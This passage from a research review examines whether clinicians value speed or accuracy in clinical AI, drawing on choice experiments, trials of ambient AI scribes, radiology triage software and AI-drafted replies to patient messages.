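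When a tool was less precise than manual work, precision mattered more than time savings. Reduced precision had a weight of −3.58, about three times as large as the gain from better precision. A less precise tool that saved an hour would be chosen only about one time in eight over one that just matched manual work. Lewandowska and colleagues calculated that a less precise tool would have to save 111 minutes per patient to compensate. That figure is an extrapolation, since the largest saving they offered was 60 minutes, and the safer reading is that none of the savings offered was enough.

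Including or excluding a single level can also change the ranking in the Australian weights. With reduced precision included, accuracy has the largest gap between its best and worst levels, at 4.73 against 2.77 for time. Without it, the accuracy gap shrinks to 1.15 and time has the largest gap, even if respondents' answers to the remaining options stay the same.

Priorities also differed within the groups. Lewandowska and colleagues divided the respondents into two sets by their pattern of answers. The larger set, about 74%, valued saving time. Time savings had no significant effect on the choices of the other 26%, who cared more about explanations and keeping a person in charge.

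The accuracy floor may not be absolute. "Reduced precision" was not quantified, so respondents could have imagined anything from a slightly untidy outline to a dangerous one. Neither experiment tested a small, stated loss of precision, so Developer 19 could still be right that physicians would accept a slightly worse tool to save a lot of time.

### American experiments on breast screening

In the dissertation *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, Hendrix (2020) asked 91 American primary care providers to choose between AI systems for reading mammograms. These doctors and nurse practitioners order mammograms but do not read them. Sensitivity was the most important of six features, accounting for 28% of the total gap in weights, followed by specificity at 18% and understandable reasoning at 16%. The other features were the radiologist's role, the supporting evidence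 and the share of patients well represented in the training data.

This is not good evidence against the German result, because saved time was not one of the features and so could not have ranked first. The providers would not have gained any reading time anyway. The closest feature was the radiologist's involvement, which affects how much work radiologists have. The providers were about equally willing to recommend a system whether radiologists checked every image or only the 30% most likely to show cancer, but they disliked having no radiologist at all.

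The experiment gives another sign of a floor on accuracy. Hendrix told respondents that an average American radiologist gives a false positive to 11% of women without cancer. Raising that rate to 15% lowered a tool's score by 1.12, while cutting it to 6% raised the score by only 0.56. A 4-point worsening from current practice therefore mattered twice as much as a 5-point improvement.

Hendrix's group later studied people who would use the software themselves. *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022) reports the choices of 66 American radiologists. They favoured a cancer detection tool with 94% sensitivity that marked fewer than a quarter of examinations. They also wanted the marks to appear only after they finished their own review.

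Unlike the sleep scorers, these radiologists chose the slower and more careful position for the AI. A preference for limiting the number of marks could come from a concern for accuracy, time or both, since a false mark is both an error and extra work.

Between 46% and 60% of the radiologists intended to adopt any of the tools offered. Another 26% to 33% were enthusiastic but put off by features they disliked. Allegretto's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* reports that the researchers considered this second group essential to getting a large majority of a practice to use AI, because the other radiologists' intentions depended mainly on attitudes they already held.

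### The review of 28 experiments

The most comprehensive evidence is *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 28 choice experiments from 27 studies. It sorts their results into 30 contexts, such as screening for breast cancer or managing depression. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, ranked first in 17 of the 30. The German experiment is the only one that the reviewers list with response time first.

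Most of the respondents were not clinicians, however. Sixteen of the 27 studies surveyed the public and five surveyed patients, who do not have to fit the tool into a working day. The reviewers list eight experiments that included health professionals:

| Respondents | Tool | Feature ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 primary care providers, United States | Mammogram reading | Effectiveness |
| 66 radiologists, United States | Breast cancer detection | Effectiveness |
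| The same 66 radiologists | Breast cancer risk prediction | Effectiveness |
| 82 radiotherapy professionals, Australia | Treatment planning | Effectiveness |
| 114 radiologists, Germany | Image analysis and faster scans | Response time |
| 362 clinicians, Ghana | Decision support on mobile phones | Interaction |
| 109 trauma surgeons, Netherlands | Decision support on mobile phones | Presentation format |
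| 39 medical staff, China (listed with 318 residents) | Eye disease screening | Interaction |

Effectiveness ranked first in four of the eight experiments, and three of those four come from Hendrix's group and concern breast cancer in the United States. In the other four, some aspect of usability ranked first. Usability is the reviewers' term for response time, presentation and the way people interact with a tool, so it covers much more than saved time. Clinicians therefore look more evenly divided than the review's overall count suggests, but eight experiments with different tools, features and ranges cannot support a more exact conclusion.

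Zhang and colleagues also report that usability was the leading feature in four of the seven contexts that involved decision support, but their list of individual results seems to show only three, from Germany, Ghana and the Netherlands. These were also the only decision-support experiments that surveyed clinicians. The other four surveyed the public, and their leading features were effectiveness (twice), responsibility and explainability. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the type of tool, but it could equally reflect who was surveyed.

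*Data over dialogue* (2025) cites interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues in which the importance of accuracy varied with what practitioners understood the system's clinical aims to be. A tool that looks for cancers a radiologist would miss must be accurate to be useful, whereas one that marks obvious lesions for a radiologist to confirm can be worth having for speed alone.

The range problem also affects the review. Zhang and colleagues point to a Chinese experiment in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% but time to diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes. A tool that is wrong in 40% of cases is much worse than a half-hour wait, so accuracy was almost certain to rank higher. The number of experiments in which each attribute ranked first therefore partly reflects the ranges the researchers chose.

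### What clinicians say in surveys and interviews

Ordinary surveys let respondents praise both speed and accuracy without choosing between them, though some come close to requiring a choice by limiting the number of answers. In *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care*, 170 clinicians at the US Veterans Health Administration named the three benefits of AI they were most enthusiastic about. Less time on administrative tasks was named by 78%, better-informed decisions by 56% and more face-to-face time with patients by 44%.

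*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* reports a similar result from the American Medical Association's 2024 survey of 1,183 physicians, who saw the most promise for AI in reducing administrative work. These answers partly reflect the kind of task, and a doctor who wants AI to take over paperwork may not accept a faster but less accurate diagnosis.

In other surveys, clinical quality ranked first. Of 587 Italian physicians in *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, 78% agreed that AI can help distinguish between possible diagnoses and 62% that it can reduce workload. These figures measure what physicians believe AI can do, not what would persuade them to use it. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025), 32 American clinicians, mostly nurses, picked the five values they considered most important for clinical AI, and the most common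 choices were safety and performance. The other values the paper reports, such as privacy and accountability, are also ethical or technical, so the survey doesn't show how clinicians would have ranked saved time.

Clinicians may want to save time for different reasons than their employers do. In *Healthcare Providers’ Perspectives on Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Adoption*, only 17% of 76 American respondents would support a higher patient load because of AI efficiency gains, and 38% were against it. A self-employed German radiologist paid per scan might well answer differently.

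Interviews show that the two concerns are closely connected. *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic et al., 2026) combines 13 studies with 238 clinicians. Many expected AI to save time, which one GP described as the aim ("for me it's the saving time"), while others expected it to add work or interrupt their thinking. Clinicians in many of the studies feared errors, and some said AI would have to be more accurate than humans to be worth having. Positive views were most common in studies where the tools were effective, saved time and fitted into existing systems. Three of the 13 studies date from 2003 to 2013 and concern older software without machine learning.

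### Why stated preferences may not predict use

None of the 28 experiments in the 2026 review compared people's choices in the experiment with what they later did. The best general evidence comes from *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025), which pooled ten studies that made this comparison for other health choices. The experiments correctly identified 89% of the people who went on to accept an option but only 52% of those who declined it.

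Suppose that 40 of 100 clinicians would really use a tool. At those rates, an experiment would correctly predict use by about 36 of them, but it would also wrongly predict use by about 29 of the other 60, so it would forecast roughly 64 users. The size of the error is uncertain, because the range around the 52% runs from 32% to 72% and such research often studies personal choices. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, for example, used decisions about flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening, whereas a hospital doctor's use of software also depends on managers, colleagues and the computer system.

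The German study has a similar gap. Von Wedel and Hagist report an average adoption probability of 81%, but only 35% of the same radiologists said they planned to invest in AI, and 46% were unsure. The 81% also excludes price. Using the study's price weight, radiologists would choose a tool with average features over no tool 62% of the time at €6 per examination.

Enthusiasm of this kind makes every tool look more attractive, so it does not necessarily distort how clinicians rank speed against accuracy. Other problems could, including the way choice experiments present time savings. They can describe a tool as 50% faster without accounting for time spent checking its output. Clinicians can also misjudge savings after they have used a tool. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 55% of clinicians said that software summarising patients' records saved them time, but the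 measured saving averaged 18 seconds per visit and was not statistically significant. If people overestimate how much time they will save, choice experiments will exaggerate their preference for speed.

A question can also make a tool's accuracy seem more useful than it is in practice. It can state that the tool finds lesions a radiologist would miss, but a radiologist using the tool sees a mark and has to decide whether to believe it. Choosing for a real patient can also make clinicians more cautious, as it seems to have done with the radiotherapy plans at Princess Margaret.

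The samples add to the uncertainty. The German and Australian researchers recruited largely through professional associations, and both acknowledge that people interested in AI were more likely to respond. In the American experiment, 69 of the 91 primary care providers joined through other participants, and Hendrix warns that the results cannot predict uptake. Respondents also often don't make the purchasing decisions. In the German study, those responsible for a budget, such as practice owners and heads of hospital departments, were significantly more sensitive to price.

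A radiology department could test at little cost whether its radiologists' stated preferences match their use of a tool. Before buying the tool, it could ask them to make a dozen choices involving time savings measured in a trial run and small, stated losses of accuracy. A year later, it could compare each person's answers with the software's record of how often they opened its output.

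## Why did AI scribes spread so quickly, and how much time do they save?

Researchers can study ambient scribes in real use, unlike the hypothetical tools in choice experiments, because American hospitals have bought them on a large scale and EHR activity logs record how long clinicians spend on their notes.

In fall 2024, Poon, Lemak and colleagues asked 67 non-profit US health systems about 37 uses of AI (*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 2025). All 43 systems that answered in full were at least developing or piloting a scribe, the only use for which this was true. Fewer systems were running scribes in some or all departments (60%) than early sepsis detection (67%) or image reading (90%). But among systems that had started work in each area, 53% reported a high degree of success with documentation tools, compared with 38% for risk prediction and 19% for diagnosis.

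Each rating is the opinion of one senior person at a health system, usually an information executive, and the 19% is five of about 26 systems. Three-quarters of the systems always measured how much staff used a tool, so a popular tool may have been more likely to count as a success. Even so, AI tools for reading images had reached nine in ten systems, and most of the systems that rated them were disappointed.

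The executives also ranked six barriers to adopting AI. Immature tools were among the top two for 77% of the systems, and low use by clinicians for only 17%. If poor workflow fit were the main reason clinical AI disappoints, low use should have ranked higher. But executives may not notice when clinicians ignore a tool, and "immature" could describe software that is inaccurate or software that connects badly to the EHR. Poon and colleagues mention both doubts about the accuracy of sepsis predictions and clinicians too distracted or too tired of alerts to act on them. Even so, the survey is evidence that the quality of the tools held back adoption in 2024.

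### How many clinicians use a scribe

The more recent national surveys found AI scribes at 73% of US hospitals and 28% of physicians using AI for documentation, but these figures cannot be compared directly. Records from individual organisations give a better view of the gap between access and use.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) pooled records from five American academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. Of the 8,581 clinicians in the sample, 1,809 (21%) had access to a scribe. The share ranged from 7% at one system to 64% at another, partly because each system set its own rules for access. Among the 1,357 clinicians with access whose usage was known, 577 (43%) used the scribe for at least half of their notes.

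Use was also uneven in an early rollout by the Permanente Medical Group in Northern California. According to the AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, the group offered a scribe to 10,000 physicians, and 3,442 of them used it in 303,266 visits over ten weeks. Those physicians averaged about nine visits a week with it, and only 968 used it more than 100 times. In the studies that count individual visits or notes, clinicians used the scribe for 18% to 38% of them. Organizations have therefore bought scribes faster than clinicians have adopted them in daily practice.

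### From conversation to signed note

In Stanford's emergency department, the physician tells the patient about the recording and starts it in a phone app. Speech recognition turns the conversation into text, and a language model turns the text into a draft note. The draft appears in the patient's EHR within minutes after the recording ends, divided into the history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The physician corrects it and signs it. Another section documents that the physician notified the patient and reviewed the draft.

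AI scribes are unusually simple to place in medical work because their output goes to the person who has to write the note anyway, at the time they would write it, and interrupts nobody. At UC Davis, a university health system in California, physicians had to watch an 11-minute video before they could start using one.

Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 UC Davis physicians, most of whom said the scribe fitted poorly into how they already worked. The draft left out past illnesses that nobody mentioned during the visit, and it could describe a physical examination only if the physician narrated it. Some physicians changed their habits to suit the software. A few recited the patient's history to the phone before entering the room, and one began to announce each new topic aloud so that the draft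 would have proper paragraphs.

### What the trials and cohorts measured

The first two randomised trials appeared in *NEJM AI* in late 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The main outcome was time-in-note, the time a clinician spends writing or editing a note, as recorded in the EHR's logs.

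Time-in-note fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX the change was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe saved 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over 20 notes.

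The physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%, but the trial averaged the time saved over all visits. If the whole saving came from the visits where they used Nabla, it was about 78 seconds for each of those visits (23 seconds ÷ 0.295). The result does not show that Nabla is better than DAX, because the plausible range for DAX includes a 9.4% saving.

The other trial took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, from August 2024 to March 2025. Sixty-six clinicians started using Abridge's scribe in three randomly chosen waves, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes, and that the scribe produced 38% of their 71,487 notes during the study. If that total includes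 notes from before each wave started, clinicians used the scribe for more than 38% of their notes once they had it.

UW Health's own announcement, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, reports that documentation time fell by 30 minutes a day. That figure matches the trial's estimate for work outside working hours, which lost statistical significance when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily values.

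Rotenstein and colleagues' study of five health systems is much larger but not randomised. They compared how clinicians' time changed after getting access to a scribe with how it changed over the same months for colleagues without one. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with access spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (about 10%) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall (about 3%). Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation, and lighter users saved 9.8. More use may bring more savings, but clinicians who benefit most from a scribe are also likely to use it most.

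In emergency medicine, the main evidence comes from Stanford. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026), by Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, analysed 10,344 encounters by 100 physicians between February 2025 and March 2026. Physicians chose when to use the scribe DAX and did so in 18.2% of encounters. After adjustment for differences between patients, documentation with DAX took 72.6 seconds less per encounter during the shift and 9.1 seconds more after it.

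Preiksaitis and colleagues point out that physicians would save about 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift of 20 encounters if they used the scribe every time. At the actual rate, they would use it in three or four encounters and save between four and five minutes.

Physicians could also have used the scribe for easier cases, since patients seen with it were younger and less severely ill. The researchers tested for this by randomly reshuffling which encounters had used the scribe, and the effect disappeared. But reshuffling would also remove an effect that came from easier cases, so the test is weaker than it looks. Better evidence against this explanation is that time spent on unrelated tasks, such as ordering tests, hardly differed between encounters with and without the scribe. Easier cases should have shortened those tasks too.

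EHR logs can miss work that happens off the screen, so researchers in Singapore sent trained observers to time it. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) covers nine experienced users and 169 consultations. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without, a difference of 48 seconds. Total time per patient, including preparation and work after the consultation, barely changed (13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without).

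| Study | Design | How often clinicians used the scribe | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | Randomised, two months | 29.5% of visits | 9.5% less, about 23 seconds per note |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, DAX | Randomised, two months | 33.5% of visits | No significant change |
| Wisconsin trial, in Consultant360 | Randomised start dates, 24 weeks | 38% of notes | 22 minutes less per day |
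| Rotenstein and colleagues | Five health systems, comparison group, not randomised | At least half of notes for 43% of clinicians with known use | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | One emergency department, not randomised | 18.2% of encounters | 73 seconds less on shift and 9 more after it, per encounter with the scribe |
| Tan | Observed sessions with and without the scribe | Every consultation in the scribe sessions | 48 seconds less per consultation |

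The figures from UCLA (for Nabla), Stanford and Singapore suggest that a scribe saves about a minute per visit when clinicians use it. Clinicians in Wisconsin saved more, roughly two minutes per note, since they saved 22 minutes a day and each wrote about 45 notes a week. At a minute per visit, a clinician with 20 visits a day could expect to save about 20 minutes by using a scribe in all of them, and about seven by using it in a third.

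Time savings may also take a while to appear. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a programme at 14 primary care practices that combined AI with human scribes. Clinicians' after-hours work was 32% higher than before on day 10 and 42% lower by day 50. These results may not apply to AI alone, but they suggest that a trial lasting a few weeks could mostly measure the extra work of learning to use the service.

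Results from late 2026 have not changed the overall picture. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which median documentation time fell modestly and notes grew longer, whereas Stanford's notes became slightly shorter. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the time to close a patient's chart fell by up to 39% at the Philadelphia-based system, and after-hours work by up to 16.6%. Closing a chart sooner doesn't necessarily mean spending fewer minutes on it, since an unfinished note can sit untouched for a day.

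Pooled results can make the effect look larger. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of studies outside emergency departments in which documentation time fell by 0.72 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. In the five health systems, it was about 106 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, so a saving of 16 minutes is only about 0.15 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because studies count time in different ways, but it is a reason not to expect the pooled effect in an ordinary clinic.

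### Why a simulation found 69%

Scribes saved much more time in a mock clinic in Toronto. For *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine primary care physicians as each saw four people playing patients, two with a scribe and two without. Documentation time fell by 69% with a scribe, from 329 seconds per visit to 100.

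In this calculation, documentation means typing, writing by hand and pasting the draft into the record. It leaves out waiting for the draft, which took 29 seconds on average, and reading it without typing, both of which are subtracted when calculating net time saved. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note was longer with the scribe, at 209 seconds against 155, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Whole visits were 62 seconds shorter with the scribe, but with so few physicians, that difference could easily be chance.

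In the films, physicians without the scribe typed for 194 seconds during the visit and 135 seconds afterwards. With it, they did not type during the visit. A doctor who types while listening saves little time by stopping, because the conversation takes as long as before, but the doctor can look at the patient instead. In Singapore, consultations were about as long with the scribe as without it, and the share of time spent in eye contact rose from 70% to 77%.

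This overlap probably explains part of the difference between the large reduction in typing and the small change in the length of the working day. The rest comes from how often physicians used the scribe. Those in Toronto had to use it whenever the study called for it, while those in everyday practice switched it on for a minority of visits. Each physician in the Toronto study also saw different patients with and without the scribe, always in the same order, which could have biased the results in either direction.

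### Why clinicians and hospitals want a tool that saves so little

All 43 health systems in the 2024 survey were working on scribes a year before the first randomised results, so hospitals did not adopt them on the strength of trials showing that they save time. Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* reports that one earlier study of DAX found that wide use of the product in its form at the time was "unlikely to generate appreciable gains". The expectation of large savings may have mattered more. The same article mentions Microsoft's claim that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago spent 24% less time drafting notes, and the AMA promised savings of an hour a day in its headline.

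The best-supported reason clinicians like AI scribes is that the tools reduce mental effort. Physicians in the DAX group at UCLA saved no measurable time, but they rated their workload 40 points lower than the control group did on a scale from 0 to 400 and scored better on burnout. In Wisconsin, scores for exhaustion and disengagement improved by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Many physicians at UC Davis said that correcting a draft takes less effort than writing a note, and some said they no longer had to keep as many details in mind.

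The clinicians knew whether they had the scribe, which could have biased those ratings. People who wanted help and received it may report feeling better whatever the software does. The problem is larger in studies without a control group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, volunteers at six health systems used a scribe for 30 days in 2024. Burnout among the 263 participants fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, according to the AMA, but some of that drop could reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. The UCLA trial provides stronger evidence because it had a control group, although its researchers think the well-being results need confirmation in larger trials.

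A hospital may buy a scribe just to ease the burden on its staff. In the 2024 survey, 72% of the health systems put reducing staff burden and improving staff satisfaction among their top two goals for AI, more than chose patient safety or efficiency. Temple Health in Philadelphia has rolled out a scribe to 400 users. Its chief medical information officer told HealthTech (2026) that the most important measure is whether physicians feel more efficient and less burned out.

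Reduced evening work is a less certain explanation for the rapid spread of AI scribes. One UC Davis physician used to write notes "at night after I put my kid to sleep" and found the scribe a great help. But across the five health systems, work outside scheduled hours fell by only 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which could be chance. The Wisconsin result depended on a few extreme days, and at Stanford after-shift work rose slightly. Some groups gained more, with after-hours work falling by 6.2 minutes among women and by 19.7 minutes among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reduced evening work may therefore explain much of the appeal to particular clinicians, but it may not explain why scribes are popular in general.

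Good placement was probably a major reason AI scribes spread so quickly. They could take over a role that hospitals already understood, without adding a new step to the visit. Human scribes were already documenting visits for some doctors. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that human scribes cut documentation time by 36% in one programme at two emergency departments. However, cost and a shortage of staff limited how many doctors could have one.

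At Stanford, use of the scribe varied widely by setting. Physicians used it in 40% of encounters when treating patients by video, 25% in the area where patients who can walk sit in chairs, and 10% in the main emergency department's rooms. Background noise, sicker patients or which doctors work where may explain part of the difference, so the figures don't isolate the effect of workflow. But because everyone had the same product, its general accuracy is unlikely to determine how much doctors use it.

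Lighter regulation may have helped vendors launch quickly. American companies have generally sold note-drafting software without the FDA authorisation that image-reading software needs, and 40% of the health systems in the 2024 survey listed regulatory uncertainty among their top two barriers to AI. However, more of those systems were running image-reading software than scribes. Regulation also cannot explain why a physician uses a scribe with one patient but not with the next.

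AI scribes generate little extra revenue relative to the enthusiasm for them. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that a scribe brings in an extra $167 per clinician per month at Medicare rates, a figure they consider conservative. In *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, Mitchell (2026) puts the cheapest commercial products at $99, and vendors usually charge per clinician per month. The extra billing could cover a cheap scribe but perhaps not an expensive one. Expected income may still have influenced executives, who can also hope to retain staff.

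AI scribes probably spread so quickly because employers pay for them. A hospital doctor can try one at no personal cost and stop at any time, whereas a German radiologist with a private practice has to decide whether a faster tool is worth its fee. Jefferson Health provides a scribe to every physician and advanced practice provider in its outpatient clinics, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘High-tech and high-touch’*. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an entire academic health system could launch a scribe at the same time. Such decisions can give thousands of clinicians access within months, and each then decides whether the tool is worth using.

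### Clinicians who leave the scribe off

Ketchersid and colleagues deliberately included physicians who had decided against using the AI scribe. Of the 25 physicians they interviewed between May and September 2025, seven had never used it, nine used it for one to ten notes a week, and nine used it for more than ten.

Many of the non-users said that they already wrote notes efficiently and that a scribe would not help. One physician, who usually copied the previous note forward, including the plan, and updated it, tried the scribe but had to delete and redo what it put into the notes. Another gave it back because "it definitely slowed me down". Physicians like these write notes so quickly on their own that waiting for the scribe and checking its work can cancel out the time it saves.

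The interviews do not include measurements of how fast these physicians worked, but data from elsewhere fit their account. In the five health systems, the clinicians who became heavy scribe users had spent about 171 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours before they had a scribe, compared with 157 for lighter users and 153 for colleagues without access. In the hybrid programme that I.M. Matters describes, the 36% of eligible clinicians who signed up had larger patient panels than the rest. Clinicians with more paperwork seem more likely to want help with it, which supports the idea that time matters to adoption even though average savings are modest.

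Non-users also gave reasons that had less to do with speed. A few valued writing the assessment and plan because it made them think, and one sometimes had a new idea about a patient while writing. The same physician did not want a phone in the room. All seven non-users split their time about equally between outpatient clinics and hospital wards, while six of the nine frequent users worked mainly in clinics. The kind of work may therefore have mattered as much as the physician's attitude.

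Several physicians doubted the drafts' accuracy enough to check them closely, and felt that the time this took reduced or cancelled the benefit. Non-users also resented being asked to test an unfinished product, and one called this "free labor". Several were open to trying the scribe again once it had improved substantially.

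## Do other clinical AI tools save time, and are they used when they do not?

Ambient scribes save about a minute per visit when clinicians use them. Other kinds of clinical AI have a weaker record of saving time. AI that reads medical images can shorten a patient's wait without reducing the radiologist's work, software that drafts replies to patients has saved little or no time overall, and an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics made visits longer in its first large study. Time savings only partly explain why clinicians rely on some of these tools and ignore others.

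### Radiology: a shorter wait, the same amount of reading

The German radiologists in the choice experiment considered tools that would make diagnosis 10% to 50% faster. Working departments have not reliably achieved such savings. In *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, Wenderott and colleagues (2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in real imaging workflows. Of the 33 that measured task time, 67% found a reduction. But when they pooled 12 studies in three separate analyses, they found no significant effect.

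Part of the reason may be that departments most often used the software as a second reader, so the radiologist had to consider its marks as well as the scan. This can catch more disease but is unlikely to save time.

Other departments let the software sort the queue, which changes how long each patient waits but not the amount of reading. Suppose 30 scans are waiting, each takes four minutes to read, and the three urgent ones are tenth, twentieth and last in line. Reading them all takes the radiologist two hours, whatever the order. The table gives the average time until the radiologist finishes a scan.

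| Order of reading | 3 urgent scans | 27 other scans | All 30 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 60 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Urgent scans first | 8 minutes | 68 minutes | 62 minutes |

Each of the three urgent patients gains 72 minutes and each of the other 27 loses 8, so the gains and losses cancel out. This is a good exchange if one of the three has a collapsed lung. But the radiologist finishes no earlier, and finishes later if checking the flags takes any time.

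How well the sorting works depends on the software's accuracy. If the software also flagged six harmless scans, and the urgent ones came third, sixth and ninth in the flagged group, the urgent patients would wait an average of 24 minutes instead of 8. An urgent patient the software missed could wait longer than with no software, because flagged scans would go first.

Sorting also needs a next step that can speed up, which was missing in the LungIMPACT trial.

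To reduce the time radiologists spend reading scans, software has to either remove some scans from their workload or shorten each reading. The Singapore clinic let doctors act on X-rays that the software labelled normal, but a radiologist still reported every one. Software that drafts the report could save dictation, but the radiologist would still have to read the scan to check the draft. On a much larger scale, hospitals have tried software that drafts replies to patients' messages, and those drafts also need careful checking.

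### Drafted replies to patient messages

American patients wrote 153% more messages to their clinicians in 2025 than in 2020, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Office visits also rose, so the messages seem to have added to clinicians' work instead of replacing visits.

AI-drafted replies appear in the EHR inbox, where clinicians can edit them or write their own. This placement is about as good as a scribe's, but clinicians have left most drafts unused.

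*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, most of which tested the drafts outside live care. In three of the live studies, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the study with 17.5% use, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Use in that study rose to 35.8% at a follow-up that added 17 nurses to the 27 physicians, so drafts that physicians don't use may still suit other staff.

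The study that reported 20% use of the drafts followed 162 clinicians before and after they got them. The clinicians spent as long as before reading messages and writing replies. They reported a lower workload and less exhaustion, but the study had no control group.

The first randomised evidence came from the University of California San Diego. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, gave AI-drafted replies to 25 primary care physicians immediately and to 27 others later, and compared them with 70 colleagues. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. Some found the drafts a helpful start or a source of kinder wording, while others thought they were too nice and suggested visits too readily.

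*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients, based on EHR logs from October 2023 to August 2024. Better instructions to the model raised the share from 12% to 20%. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median time of 331 seconds for replies that started from a draft and 355 seconds for replies written from scratch.

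Skimming unused drafts can cancel out a saving of 24 seconds per draft used. Suppose a clinician answers 100 messages and starts from a draft for 19 of them, which saves about 7.6 minutes. Glancing at each of the 81 unused drafts for six seconds would take 8.1 minutes, more than the time saved. The New York software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave clinicians more to skim.

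*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in a Dutch hospital used drafts in 58% of replies, far more often than clinicians in the American studies. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, they typically kept about 86% of it, and they finished writing sooner. But they took longer to start, and their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. Because low use cannot explain this result, it is stronger evidence than the American studies that drafts fail to save time even when people like them.

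| Study | Share of drafts used | Measured time | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 clinicians, in Hu and colleagues | 20% | No change in reading, writing or total reply time | Before and after |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | – | Longer reading, no change in reply time | Randomised start, plus a comparison group |
| 75 staff in New York, in NYU | 19.4% | 24 seconds less per reply that used a draft | Comparison of EHR logs |
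| Dutch hospital, in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* | 58% | Shorter writing, longer reading, no overall change | Observational |

### Faster replies from a slower inbox

The largest study so far of AI-drafted replies to patient messages covered 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre between March 2023 and May 2025. The centre switched on the drafts across the organisation in December 2024. Two writers gave the study nearly opposite headlines. Overton (2026) stressed the speed in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, while Yesil (2026) stressed the delay in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*.

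Yesil reports that turnaround time lengthened by 8.6% overall after the drafting tool launched, but was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. Clinicians probably choose to use drafts for simple questions that they would have answered quickly anyway, so the 29.5% figure is likely to overstate how much a draft shortens turnaround. The tool may not have caused the 8.6% increase either, because the number of messages was rising over those years and other changes could have slowed replies.

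Turnaround time also measures how long the patient waits, not how long the clinician works. The overall share of replies that clinicians sent outside working hours did not change significantly. Drafts were associated with a lower share of after-hours replies to daytime questions about test results (by 3.67 percentage points) and a higher share to messages that arrived in the evening or at weekends (by 4.52 points). Doctors may be more likely to answer from home when a draft is ready.

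The editing explains much of the lost time. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study of which corrections took physicians the most time. Messages that needed a clinical interpretation took the longest to fix, but scheduling details took the most time in total because physicians had to correct them so often. This suggests that a hospital could remove many small corrections by giving the software access to its appointment system, without making the model better at medicine.

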